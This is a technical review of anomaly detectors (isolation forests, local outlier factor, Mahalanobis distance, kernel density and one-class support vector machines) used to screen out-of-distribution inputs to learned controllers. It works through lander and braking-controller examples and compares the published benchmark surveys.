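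For a screen, masking is mainly a problem of dirty fitting data, because the forest doesn't change while the lander flies.

### Slanted cuts

Each cut in a standard forest uses one feature, so on a plot of two features every cut is horizontal or vertical. Hariri and colleagues showed how this distorts the scores by fitting a forest to two round clusters centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). The forest also gave low scores, which indicate normal inputs, to the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), which they call "ghost" clusters. The cuts are concentrated at values where the data are dense and extend across the plot, so the empty areas where these bands cross get many cuts and therefore low scores.

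Leg contact at a height of 1.2 lies in a similar empty area of the lander's data. If a tree cuts on height first, the upper branch contains no examples of leg contact, so the tree cannot cut on contact there. The faulty observation then ends up among ordinary high-altitude ones.

The extended isolation forest uses slanted cuts instead. At each branch, the program draws a random direction **n**, with every coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and a random point **p** within the range of the data there. An observation **x** goes left if

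(**x** − **p**) · **n** ≤ 0

and right otherwise. Setting all but one coordinate of **n** to zero gives the standard forest again, and intermediate versions use some of the features in each cut.

Hariri and colleagues compared the two forests on artificial data and on several public datasets. For the artificial data, they fitted each forest to 2,000 normal points and then added 200 anomalies.

| Data | AUROC, standard | AUROC, extended |
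|---|---|---|
| One round cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 |
| Two round clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 |
| Points along a sine wave | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Cardio | 0.888 | 0.915 |
| Ionosphere | 0.850 | 0.913 |
| Mammography | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Satellite | 0.714 | 0.778 |

The artificial data were designed to expose the weakness, so the smaller gains on the public datasets are a better guide to what an engineer can expect. Slanted cuts also require the engineer to rescale the features first, because the cuts add features together and a feature with a large range can dominate their direction. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) uses this dependence deliberately, weighting the cut directions to make the score more sensitive to chosen features.

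The extended forest still needs a range check. In the tests with round clusters, its scores rose with distance from the centre but levelled off far away.

### Robust random cut forest

Guha and colleagues changed both how the forest picks features and how it scores inputs. Their robust random cut forest picks a feature with probability proportional to its range in the current branch, so a feature with a range of 10 is ten times as likely to be cut next as one with a range of 1.

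This helps when most features are irrelevant. Guha and colleagues generated two clusters of 1,000 points that differed in only one of 30 features, and put ten anomalies between them. A standard forest made most of its cuts in the other 29 features. In ten trials, it scored between 48 and 430 points at least as high as the highest-scoring anomaly. The new method usually placed all ten anomalies among the 20 highest scores.

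Liu and colleagues had reported that isolation forest works well with many irrelevant features. Both findings can be right, because Guha and colleagues fitted the standard forest to all the data rather than to small subsamples, and put the anomalies in a central gap, where the forest is weak even without irrelevant features. Their own method depends on sensible scaling, because an irrelevant feature with the largest range gets most of the cuts.

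To score an input, the program temporarily inserts it into each tree, which pushes every point in the neighbouring branch one level deeper. The input's displacement is the number of points pushed down, averaged over the trees. A distant point usually separates near the top of the tree and pushes down almost all the data.

Inserting the new point also solves the out-of-range problem, because the program widens the range to include that point before it chooses a cut. For example, a standard forest built on the clean values 1, 2, 3 and 10 would give inputs of 11 and 100 the same score. With insertion, their expected displacements are 1.34 and 3.76, out of a maximum of 4.

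Plain displacement is vulnerable to masking. If 10 and 10.5 are both in the tree, removing 10 may move only 10.5. Guha and colleagues therefore also consider removing groups of points, and divide the displacement by the size of the group. Removing both high values moves the other three points, which gives a displacement of 1.5 per point instead of 1. The score uses the largest displacement per point.

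On the taxi data, with 256 samples per tree, 87 per cent of this method's alarms were genuine, compared with 42 per cent for isolation forest. The detection rates were closer, at 44 and 37 per cent. Guha and colleagues chose the thresholds using labelled anomalies.

### A reduced forest for a braking controller

A robust random cut forest becomes large and slow if it stores every clean observation. *Reduced Robust Random Cut Forest for Out-Of-Distribution detection in machine learning models* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) presents a smaller version for screening inputs to learned regressors, including controllers that output a continuous command.

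The procedure starts with a forest built on a small random sample. It then inserts the remaining observations one at a time, keeping each only if its displacement is at least the average for those already chosen. This removes most observations from crowded regions and keeps those from sparse ones. The alarm threshold is the highest displacement among the observations kept. During operation, the program inserts each new input, scores it and deletes it, so the forest stays fixed.

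Vardhan and Sztipanovits tested the screen on a simulated car whose learned controller had to brake for a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead. The controller received the distance, the speed and the road's friction. In training, the car's initial speed was between 40 and 70 miles an hour. The procedure reduced 367,035 training observations to 11,134, 3 per cent of the original number.

In one run under the training conditions, the score stayed below the threshold throughout. In a second run, the obstacle moved towards the car at 2 metres a second, and the score started below the threshold but rose above it as the car approached. In a third, the car started at 75 miles an hour, and the score hovered around the threshold before rising well above it. The controller crashed in both altered conditions.

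A range check on speed would have caught the faster car at the first step. It could miss the moving obstacle, because each reading can look ordinary while the combination of distance and speed drifts away from the training data. Vardhan and Sztipanovits do not report how much braking distance remained when the alarm came, so it isn't clear whether a fallback could have prevented the crash.

They also tested a camera-based braking controller trained in dry weather. The procedure kept 1,050 of 8,197 images. In a stream of mostly dry frames, the screen flagged single rainy frames and short bursts of light, medium and heavy rain.

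These results demonstrate only that the method can work on a controller's inputs. Vardhan and Sztipanovits did not compare the screen with another detector or measure a false-alarm rate over many clean runs.

### Memory and scoring time

A standard forest is small enough for most control computers. *Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) gives 255 cuts and 256 leaves for a tree that isolates each of 256 observations, so a hundred such trees have 51,100 nodes. At 8 bytes per node, enough for a feature number, a cut value and a link to the next branch, they take up about 409 kilobytes.

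Researchers disagree on whether isolation forest suits the smallest devices. *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (2025), a review, describes it as popular on embedded devices partly because it needs little memory, and cites a version that used less than 160 kilobytes. *K-Means Based TinyML Anomaly Detection and Distributed Model Reuse* (2026) describes its memory and computing demands as a drawback on microcontrollers. Whether it is suitable depends on the size of the forest. *Federated Isolation Forest for Efficient Anomaly Detection on Edge IoT Systems* (2025) describes an effort to fit one on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of working memory. At 8 bytes per node, the default forest would not fit in that memory, but one with 50 trees would take about 204 kilobytes.

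Scoring an observation takes at most eight comparisons per tree, or 800 for the whole forest, which is very little work for a 20-millisecond control loop. A fully extended forest on the lander's eight features needs eight multiplications at each cut, or up to 6,400 per observation, and must store a direction for every cut.

If each of its 100 trees holds all 11,134 points kept for the braking controller, the reduced random cut forest has about 2.2 million nodes, more than 40 times as many as the standard forest. On average, the time to insert a point grows with the logarithm of the number of points, but in the worst case it grows linearly. Vardhan and Sztipanovits suggest running the trees in parallel and leave the test of real-time performance to future work.

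## Local outlier factor and other distance and density detectors

Distance and density detectors measure how far an input lies from the clean data, whereas an isolation forest only counts cuts. Most of these detectors therefore give higher scores the further an input moves from the recorded states. Many of them have to store the recordings and search them for every input, which takes more memory and computing time than an isolation forest.

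Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced local outlier factor in *LOF* (2000) because a single distance threshold works badly on data with both tight and loose regions. Their example has 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the loose points are to one another, any distance threshold that flags it also flags many normal points in the loose cluster.

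### Calculating the factor

The engineer chooses a number of neighbours, k. The calculation then has four steps.

1. Find the **k-distance** of each clean point, which is the distance to its kth nearest clean point. It is small where the data are crowded. An input's neighbours are the k clean points nearest to it, plus any that tie for last place.

2. Find the **reachability distance** from the input x to each neighbour o:

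   reach(x, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(x, o)}

Here d is the ordinary distance. If x lands almost on top of a clean point, d is close to zero and would make the area look far denser than it is. Using the neighbour's k-distance as a minimum limits this effect.

3. Find the **local reachability density**, which is the inverse of the average reachability distance:

   lrd(x) = 1 / (mean of reach(x, o) over the neighbours)

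   This turns distances into a measure of crowding.

4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the input's own density to get the **local outlier factor**:

   LOF(x) = (mean of lrd(o) over the neighbours) / lrd(x)

   The division makes the score relative to local conditions and removes the units.

A factor near 1 means that the input's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a factor of 3 means that they are about a third as crowded. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside an even cluster score close to 1. For example, if the largest reachability distance in the cluster is 20 per cent more than the smallest, those points score between 0.83 and 1.2.

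### A lander with two regimes

Suppose a screen reads only the lander's sideways speed, in arbitrary units. The lander hovers precisely, with clean readings of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and manoeuvres loosely, with clean readings of 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. The screen uses k = 2 and receives two new inputs, 1.0 and 16.

| | Input 1.0 | Input 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest clean points | 0.5 and 0.4 | 15 and 14 |
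| Distances to them | 0.5 and 0.6 | 1 and 2 |
| Their k-distances | 0.2 and 0.1 | 2 and 1 |
| Reachability distances | 0.5 and 0.6 | 2 and 2 |
| Density at the input | 1/0.55 = 1.82 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Density at each neighbour | 1/0.15 = 6.67 | 1/1.5 = 0.67 |
| Local outlier factor | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| Distance to the second neighbour | 0.6 | 2 |

The manoeuvring readings have the same pattern as the hovering readings but are ten times as far apart. An input of 1.0 is beyond the hovering readings by five times their normal spacing, while an input of 16 is beyond the manoeuvring readings by only their normal spacing. Local outlier factor therefore ranks 1.0 as more unusual, whereas the distance to the second neighbour ranks 16 higher.

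The clean points have factors between 0.83 and 1.25, so a threshold of 1.25 would flag both inputs, though 16 only narrowly. The clean points' distances to their second neighbour go up to 2, so a distance threshold of 2 would flag neither input.

An engineer wants the first ranking when the tight clustering reflects how the machine works. A lander that has always hovered at speeds below 0.5 and now drifts at 1.0 may have a faulty engine or speed sensor. A speed of 16 during a manoeuvre in which speeds vary widely is only slightly outside the usual range.

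Plain distance gives the better ranking when the danger depends on how far an input is from the training data. If the controller can handle any speed within 0.8 of one in its training data, a speed of 1.0 is safe and a speed of 16 may not be. Distance is also better when the tight clustering is an artefact. A simulator without sensor noise may produce hovering readings much closer together than real ones, and a screen based on local outlier factor could then flag ordinary noise.

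Local outlier factor can also give odd results between regimes. An input of 5 has its two nearest neighbours among the hovering readings and scores about 30. An input of 6 has its two nearest neighbours among the manoeuvring readings and scores 3.0. That is lower than the score for an input of 1.0, even though 6 is four units from the nearest clean reading and 1.0 is only half a unit away.

### Scoring new inputs against fixed clean data

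When fitting the detector, the program stores every clean point with its k-distance and density. To score a new input, it looks for neighbours only among those points and uses their stored values, without adding the input to the clean data. According to scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor*, new inputs are never neighbours of one another, even when scored as a batch.

This matters when a fault produces many similar readings. If a jammed sensor reports 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the program compares each reading with the hovering data and gives it a factor of 3.7 or 3.8. If the same three readings were in the fitting data, each would have the other two as its neighbours, and their factors would be between 0.88 and 1.33.

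The engineer shouldn't use this mode to rescore the fitting data, because each point then counts as its own neighbour. In the example, a clean reading of 0.5 has a factor of 1.25, but rescoring it gives 1.00. A threshold set from such scores would be too low, so the engineer should use the calibration flights instead. The library's default threshold of 1.5 is also unsuitable, because it isn't based on the false-alarm rate the engineer wants. In the example, it would flag a reading of 1.0 and pass a reading of 16.

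### Choosing k

Breunig and colleagues recommend a k of at least 10, because with smaller values the scores fluctuate by chance, and some points score well above 1 even in evenly spread data. They found that 10 to 20 usually worked well, and scikit-learn uses 20 by default. *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data* (2026) lists three other rules from earlier work: a constant 30, 5·log n and 0.03·n, where n is the number of points. For 60,000 clean lander steps, these rules set k to 30, about 55 (with natural logarithms) and 1,800.

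*A New Local Distance-Based Outlier Detection Approach for Scattered Real-World Data* (2009), which presents a related detector, argues that k should exceed the number of independent directions in which the data vary, because surrounding a point takes at least that many neighbours. For the lander's eight numbers, k should therefore be at least 9. But a very large k makes a local method behave like a global one.

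The factor can rise and fall as k increases, so Breunig and colleagues suggest calculating it for a range of k and taking the highest value. This adds little work because finding the neighbours takes most of the time.

Xu, Kakde and Chaudhuri (2019), in *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning Method for Local Outlier Factor*, choose k without labelled faults. For each k, their program takes the m points with the highest factors and the m with the next highest, and compares the logarithms of their factors:

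T = (mean of the top group − mean of the next group) / √((sum of the two variances) / m)

The program picks the k with the largest T. On three small datasets it picked 14, 16 and 48, and the AUROCs were within 0.013 of the best among the values tried. Two of the datasets had no anomalies in the fitting data, as is usual for a screen. The third had eight measurements from a metal-etching machine, with only 95 normal wafers for fitting.

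Near-copies from consecutive steps also distort the local outlier factor. In the earlier example, the spacing was 0.03 within a flight and 0.15 between flights. With k = 2, the neighbours of most clean steps come from the same flight, so the stored densities reflect a spacing of about 0.03. A normal step from a new flight then scores about 0.15/0.03, or 5. Keeping only every tenth step of each fitting flight removes most of this effect.

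### Duplicates, clustered faults and neighbouring regimes

Duplicates cause enormous scores when a reading occurs more than k times in the fitting data. Scikit-learn caps the density of these copies at 10 billion, so a normal input 0.01 away gets an outlier factor of about 100 million. *Fix LocalOutlierFactor's output for data with duplicated samples* (HenriqueProj, 2024) proposed a correction, and scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* added a warning during fitting. That warning does not appear in the mode for scoring new inputs, so anyone building a screen has to check for duplicates separately.

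Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different locations, which handles exact copies but not near-copies. A lander resting on the pad might produce thousands of readings about 0.0001 apart, and an input 0.01 away would still score about 100. The engineer can prevent such high scores by setting a minimum reachability distance equal to the sensor's normal noise.

Masking affects local outlier factor if the fitting data contain more than k similar faults. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. Members of the group of 10 stand out when k is between 10 and 35, but members of the group of 35 stand out only when k is at least 45. In the earlier masking example, k would have to be over 600 to expose the 600 jammed height readings. Searching the recordings for repeated values is a much easier way to find them.

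Local outlier factor can also give false alarms where a loose cluster borders a dense one. *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* (Goldstein and Uchida, 2016) describes a normal point at the edge of a loose cluster with five of its six nearest neighbours in a denser one. The point gets a high factor because those neighbours are in a much denser area. A lander that slows from a loose manoeuvre into a precise hover could trigger this error at the same moment in every flight.

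### High dimension

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose each reading has d independent Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two fault-free readings then has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of 2√(2d). A fault that shifts one feature by five standard deviations adds 25 to this squared distance on average, regardless of d.

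| Features | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Average added by the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 25 |
| 400 | 800 | 57 | 25 |

The fault adds about three standard deviations with eight features, which is easy to notice, but less than half of one with 400, so ordinary variation in the other features hides it.

Goldstein and Uchida tested 19 detectors on a speech dataset with 400 features, and almost all did about as well as chance. Neighbour-based detectors did better with a k of only 2 to 4, reaching AUROCs of up to 0.78, but an engineer without labelled faults could not have known to choose so small a k. This is a single dataset, and the number of features may matter less than how independently they vary. Breunig and colleagues found sensible outliers among television images described by 64 colour features each. The 64 hidden units of a lander controller may likewise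 vary in only a few independent ways.

Some engineers reduce the number of features before searching for neighbours. Xu and colleagues took datasets with 28 to 784 features and replaced the features with 3 or 10 random combinations of them to make the search fast enough. They advise keeping as many dimensions as the computer can handle. A fault in one sensor may barely affect three random combinations of 36 features.

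### Nearest-neighbour distance

The simplest alternative scores an input by its distance to the kth nearest clean point, or by its average distance to the k nearest. According to Goldstein and Uchida, practitioners often prefer the average. With k = 2, the average is 0.55 for the input 1.0 and 1.5 for the input 16.

This score treats a given distance as equally unusual everywhere in the data. It typically fails by missing small departures from a tight regime, like the hovering lander's drift to 1.0. The score also depends on the scaling and number of features, so a threshold set on one machine is of little use on another.

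Goldstein and Uchida recommend a global detector, and this one in particular, when the kind of anomaly to expect is unclear. They found that local outlier factor raises many false alarms when only global anomalies matter. They fitted and scored their detectors on the same data, anomalies included, so this advice may not fully apply to a screen fitted to clean flights.

### Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean mean, which Seligmann and colleagues applied to hidden-layer features, also works on raw observations. Mittag and colleagues used it on the lander. Both groups added a small number to each feature's variance where the calculation would otherwise be unstable.

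Squared Mahalanobis distance is good at finding inputs that break the correlations between features. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. An input of (1, 1) then scores about 1, while (1, −1) scores 40, although each value is ordinary on its own. Local outlier factor with ordinary distances can miss such a point, as Goldstein and Uchida show with a small example. An engineer can use Mahalanobis distance to find the neighbours instead, as MathWorks does in its example with 60 features.

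The main assumption is that the clean data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. The lander's data badly violate this assumption because they come from two regimes. The mean of the 12 clean readings is 6.375, so an input of 6.375 scores zero, the most normal score possible, although the lander never flies at that speed.

Fitting a separate ellipse to each regime and using the smaller distance solves this problem. The input 1.0 is then 4.4 standard deviations from the nearer mean and the input 16 is 2.0, so the two rank in the same order as under local outlier factor. The input 6.375 is 3.6 standard deviations away.

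For normally distributed data, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, which gives a threshold. With eight features, one clean input in a thousand should score above about 26. The movement data in MathWorks's example failed a check for normality, so the guide sets the threshold from the observed distances instead. The chi-square threshold doesn't apply to the lander either, because its leg contacts are always 0 or 1 and so aren't normally distributed.

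*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies both ordinary and robust Mahalanobis distance to the states a controller encounters. A robust fit limits the influence of outliers in the fitting data. If the recordings are already clean, a robust fit can make detection worse, because scikit-learn's version excludes points outside the central group. It could exclude touchdown data, for example, and then give every landing a high outlier score.

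### Kernel density

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually bell-shaped, on every clean point and adds up the bumps at the input:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K_h(x − xᵢ)

K_h is the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. The anomaly score is −log p(x), so inputs in sparse areas score higher. The estimate makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data and can describe regimes separated by a gap.

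Kernel density estimation assumes that one bandwidth suits all the data. With a bandwidth of 1, the density at the drifting hover speed of 1.0 is 1.8 times the density at 12.5, a normal manoeuvring speed, so the faulty reading looks more normal than the manoeuvring one. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the density at 12.5 is only twice that at 1.0, and both are close to zero. A threshold that catches the drift would then also produce false alarms during manoeuvres.

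According to Mittag and colleagues, the method does poorly mainly when the bandwidth is badly chosen or there are many features. With many features, most of the space contains no clean points, so a narrow bandwidth leaves gaps in the estimated region of normal operation and a wide one blurs its edges.

### One-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the clean data. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, its score can be written as

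z = ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Fitting determines the offset ρ and the weights αᵢ. Inputs with positive scores lie outside the boundary. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, but most of the weights are zero, so the program stores only the points with nonzero weights, called support vectors. Far from all the clean data, the sum is close to zero, so scores level off at ρ and inputs there still lie outside the boundary.

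The engineer sets two parameters, ν and γ. The first is roughly the share of normal inputs that will fall outside the boundary, and the second controls the width of the kernel. According to scikit-learn's guide, there is no exact formula for choosing γ. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) tries nine values, from 0.01 to 100.

The detector uses one kernel width for the whole boundary and typically fails when that width is wrong. The boundary can enclose the gap between two regimes if the kernel is too wide, or close around individual clean points and reject normal inputs between them if it is too narrow. Outliers in the fitting data can also pull the boundary outwards.

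Fitting a one-class support vector machine can be slow, because the time grows at least with the square of the number of points. On 46,464 space shuttle records with nine features, Goldstein and Uchida's took about five and a half hours, compared with 105 seconds for local outlier factor. Automatically tuning the kernel parameter γ took most of the five and a half hours.

### Storage and time per input

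The table compares the detectors after each is fitted to 60,000 lander steps with eight features, assuming 8 bytes per number or tree node. The neighbour searches here check every clean point. The one-class support vector machine has 600 support vectors, the fewest possible when ν is 0.01.

| Detector | Storage | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, 100 trees | 409 kB | up to 800 comparisons |
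| Local outlier factor | 4.8 MB | 60,000 distances |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 3.8 MB | 60,000 distances |
| Mahalanobis distance | under 1 kB | 72 multiplications |
| Kernel density | 3.8 MB | 60,000 distances and exponentials |
| One-class support vector machine | 43 kB | 600 distances and exponentials |

At 50 inputs a second, computing 60,000 distances per input takes 24 million squared differences a second. A desktop processor can do this easily, but a small microcontroller may not keep up. Keeping only every tenth clean step cuts storage and computation by a factor of ten, which brings local outlier factor's memory use close to the forest's.

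A search tree can avoid checking every point. *Benchmarking Nearest Neighbor Searches in Python* (2013) reports that the time to find neighbours for all N points grows as about N² without a tree and usually as N log N with one. The benefit shrinks as features are added. In Breunig and colleagues' tests, an index worked very well with two and five features but much less well with 10 and 20. The lander's eight features fall between five and 10, so an engineer would have to time searches with and without a tree and check that the slowest fits within 20 milliseconds.

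### Matching the detector to the data

| Clean data and purpose | Detector to try first |
|---|---|
| One roughly elliptical cloud with correlated features | Mahalanobis distance |
| A few known regimes, each roughly elliptical | Mahalanobis distance, fitted to each regime |
| Tight and loose regimes, where small local departures matter | Local outlier factor |
| Irregular shape, with the same tolerance everywhere | Nearest-neighbour distance |
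| Very few features and similar spacing throughout | Kernel density |
| A few thousand points with a curved boundary and little storage | One-class support vector machine |
| Large recordings, features on different scales and little time per input | Isolation forest with a range check |

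## What comparative surveys measure and what they found

The recommendations in the table above are based on how each detector works. Researchers have also compared detectors experimentally, running up to 33 of them on up to 121 datasets. Their rankings disagree, often for identifiable reasons that affect how useful a ranking is to someone building a screen.

### The usual protocol

Most comparisons reuse tables collected for another purpose, usually classification. Each row is one case, such as a patient or a handwritten digit, and each column is a measurement. Researchers label some classes normal and others abnormal, and often keep only a few abnormal rows. For example, Goldstein and Uchida used measurements of handwritten digits, treated every digit except 4 as normal, and kept ten 4s as anomalies.

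The researcher then fits the detector to the whole table, including the anomalies but not the labels, and scores the same rows. The researcher uses the labels only to calculate the AUROC. Some researchers average the AUROCs over all datasets. Others rank the detectors on each dataset and average the ranks, so that one extreme result counts for less.

A significance test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Under the widely used Nemenyi test, two average ranks must differ by at least

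CD = q √(m(m + 1) / 6N)

Here m is the number of detectors, N is the number of datasets, and q is a constant that grows slowly with m. With 17 detectors and 47 datasets, q is about 3.46 and the required gap is 3.6 places.

*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reviews twelve popular detectors and reports that earlier comparisons differed in which class they treated as the anomaly, how they split the data and how they chose each detector's settings.

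### How the protocol affects the ranking

A detector can perform badly when the data it is fitted to includes anomalies. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) compared 33 detectors on 52 datasets. One dataset, called http, contains 567,498 network connections, 2,211 of them attacks, but only 72 attacks remain after duplicates are removed. Isolation forest had an AUROC of 1.00. Scoring each connection by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours gave an AUROC of 0.15, far worse than guessing, because an attack's nearest neighbours are its own copies, at a distance of zero.

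That one result accounts for nearly all of isolation forest's lead over neighbour distance in the study. Over the 50 datasets Bouman and colleagues analysed, isolation forest had a mean AUROC of 0.759 and neighbour distance had 0.741. Without the http dataset, the means would be about 0.754 and 0.753. A screen fitted to clean data would not have this problem, because its stored points would not include the attacks.

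When Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly six times in both the fitting and test data for *ADBench*, the AUROC of the typical unsupervised detector fell by 16 per cent.

Including anomalies in the fitting data can also make a detector look better than it is. Isolation forest places its cuts within the range of the fitting data, and extreme anomalies widen that range, so the trees can separate them from the rest. A survey that scores the same data it used for fitting therefore does not test the forest's weakness on inputs outside that range.

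Settings affect some detectors more than others. Goldstein and Uchida ran each neighbour-based detector with many values of k between 10 and 50 and averaged the AUROCs. On a dataset of satellite images, local outlier factor averaged 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across the values of k, while neighbour distance averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Reporting only the best k would therefore have raised local outlier factor's result considerably but barely changed neighbour distance's.

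Goldstein and Uchida object to picking the best k because doing so uses the labels. They average results over a range of k instead, which gives the expected result of picking k at random from that range. This average suits an engineer who has only clean data. An engineer who can inject faults can tune k a little, which makes results from tuned detectors more relevant.

Two versions of the same detector can also rank far apart. Cluster-based local outlier factor groups the data into clusters and scores each row by its distance to a large cluster. The original version multiplies this distance by the size of the row's cluster. In Bouman and colleagues' study, the original came last, with a mean AUROC of 0.515, while the version without the multiplication came ninth, with 0.740. A detector of this name had the best average result of the unsupervised detectors in Han and colleagues' *ADBench*.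 It was probably the version without the multiplication, because the study took most of its unsupervised detectors from PyOD, a Python library that leaves it out by default.

Researchers sometimes adjust the datasets after seeing the results. Bouman and colleagues dropped datasets on which nearly every detector scored between 0.4 and 0.6, reasoning that these probably contained no discernible anomalies. They also swapped the normal and abnormal labels in three datasets where detectors did worse than chance. These steps make sense for comparing detectors, but the resulting averages are a poor guide to how well a detector will screen inputs, because an engineer can't exclude a lander fault that every detector misses.

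### Surveys from 2015 to 2022

Bouman and colleagues summarise seven earlier surveys, including those by Goldstein and Uchida and by Han and colleagues. The other five are by Emmott and colleagues (2015), Campos and colleagues (2016), Domingues and colleagues (2018), Steinbuss and Böhm (2021), and Soenen and colleagues (2021).

| Survey | Detectors | Datasets | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmott and colleagues | 8 | 19 | Isolation forest best overall; local outlier factor or an angle-based detector for data with several clusters |
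| Campos and colleagues | 12, all based on neighbours | 11, plus variants | Local outlier factor significantly better than several others |
| Goldstein and Uchida | 19 | 10 | Neighbour distance for global anomalies, local outlier factor for local ones |
| Domingues and colleagues | 14 | 15 | Isolation forest and a robust kernel density estimate best, the latter often too slow |
| Steinbuss and Böhm | 4 | 19, plus variants | Neighbour distance and isolation forest for global anomalies; local outlier factor for local and dependency anomalies |
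| Soenen and colleagues | 6 | 16 | Isolation forest narrowly best |
| Han and colleagues | 14 unsupervised, 16 others | 57 | No unsupervised detector significantly better than the rest |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Isolation forest came first or joint first in three of the surveys, and neither Campos and colleagues nor Goldstein and Uchida tested it. Local outlier factor did well mainly where the anomalies were local or the data had several clusters.

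Soenen and colleagues tuned each detector on a small labelled sample and tested it on a much larger one. One-class support vector machines ranked last unless they had a substantially larger tuning sample than the other detectors. They may therefore perform poorly when ν and γ have to be set without any recorded faults.

Goldstein and Uchida built two datasets from the handwritten digits to separate global from local anomalies. In the global dataset, the digit 8 is normal and the anomalies come from all the other digits. The local dataset is the one with ten 4s.

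| Dataset | Neighbour distance | Local outlier factor | Histogram detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, global anomalies | 0.987 | 0.850 | 0.748 |
| Digits, local anomalies | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.680 |
| Space shuttle | 0.942 | 0.513 | 0.993 |
| Network traffic | 0.975 | 0.596 | 0.999 |

Local outlier factor's advantage on the local digits is too small to be meaningful, because there are only ten anomalies and each can change the AUROC by up to 0.1. It loses by large margins on the other three datasets.

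The histogram detector scores each feature separately and adds up the results, so it can't detect a dependency anomaly, but it was the best of the 19 detectors on four of the ten datasets. This suggests that many anomalies in these datasets are extreme in a single feature, and a range check might catch them too. The lander's harder faults, such as delayed readings, don't produce extreme values in a single feature.

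Han and colleagues ran a separate test with the artificial anomalies described earlier. Local outlier factor was significantly better than the other unsupervised detectors on local anomalies, and neighbour distance was significantly better on global ones. Local outlier factor came second on dependency anomalies but did badly on clustered ones, where a one-class support vector machine did best. The main ranking in *ADBench* uses the datasets' own labels, so Bouman and colleagues' description of its anomalies as synthetic applies only to this separate test.

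In that main ranking, most detectors that learned from a few labelled anomalies beat the best unsupervised detector when only 1 per cent of the anomalies were labelled. With artificial local anomalies, none matched local outlier factor until more than half of the anomalies were labelled. Han and colleagues suggest that a few examples can't represent all the ways a point may be locally unusual. Recorded faults are therefore likely to help most when future faults resemble them.

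### Global and local datasets in Bouman's comparison

Bouman and colleagues averaged each detector's AUROC over a range of sensible settings, as Goldstein and Uchida had done. They then grouped the datasets by which detectors did well on them. They called 32 datasets global and 17 local, and one fitted neither group.

| Detector | All datasets | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 | 0.849 | 0.646 |
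| Robust Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.805 | 0.702 |
| Isolation forest | 0.759 | 0.837 | 0.637 |
| Distance to the kth neighbour | 0.745 | 0.770 | 0.722 |
| Kernel density | 0.743 | 0.782 | 0.693 |
| Average distance to k neighbours | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.737 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.573 |
| Local outlier factor, highest over k | 0.643 | 0.615 | 0.708 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.617 | 0.580 | 0.695 |

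The researchers conclude that two detectors are enough for data of this kind: extended isolation forest in general, and average neighbour distance where local anomalies are likely. Local outlier factor performed slightly better in both groups when each point was given its highest score over a range of k, as Breunig and colleagues recommended.

The split into global and local is partly circular. Bouman and colleagues called a group of datasets local because local outlier factor and similar detectors did well on it, so those detectors were bound to look better there. They did not examine the anomalies themselves, but the two datasets of digits give the split some independent support, since each fell into the expected group.

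The overall winner depends on how many datasets of each kind the collection contains. If a share p of them is local, the means in the table give

extended isolation forest: 0.849 − 0.203p

average neighbour distance: 0.755 − 0.018p

local outlier factor: 0.580 + 0.115p

About 35 per cent of the datasets in this collection are local, and extended isolation forest leads. Neighbour distance would overtake it if just over half were local. Local outlier factor would overtake the forest only if about 85 per cent were local, and it would never overtake neighbour distance, which did better in both groups.

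A change in data preparation also changed which detector performed best, or at least contributed to the change. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, the preprint of the same study, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) tested 32 detectors and recommended the distance to the kth neighbour for general use. This method significantly outperformed 14 other detectors, the same number that extended isolation forest outperformed in the journal version.

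In the preprint, the researchers removed duplicate rows from every dataset. This cut the donors dataset from 619,326 rows to 35,421, and donors was placed in the local group instead of the global one. The two versions also differ in some of their datasets and settings, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from removing the duplicates.

### The conflict over local outlier factor

Local outlier factor was among the best detectors in Campos and colleagues' survey, but it ranked 26th of 33 by mean AUROC in Bouman and colleagues'. The mix of datasets explains part of the difference. In Bouman and colleagues' survey, it ranked eighth on the local datasets but 29th on the global ones, which lowered its overall rank because they made up about two thirds of the collection.

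Bouman and colleagues think the number of anomalies also matters, because Campos and colleagues used a few datasets with a low share of them. In a breast cancer dataset in the later study, 239 of 683 rows are anomalies. With k no higher than 29, these anomalies can mask one another, and local outlier factor scored an AUROC of only 0.40. Neighbour distance scored 0.98, presumably because the anomalies are widely scattered and so are far from even their nearest neighbours.

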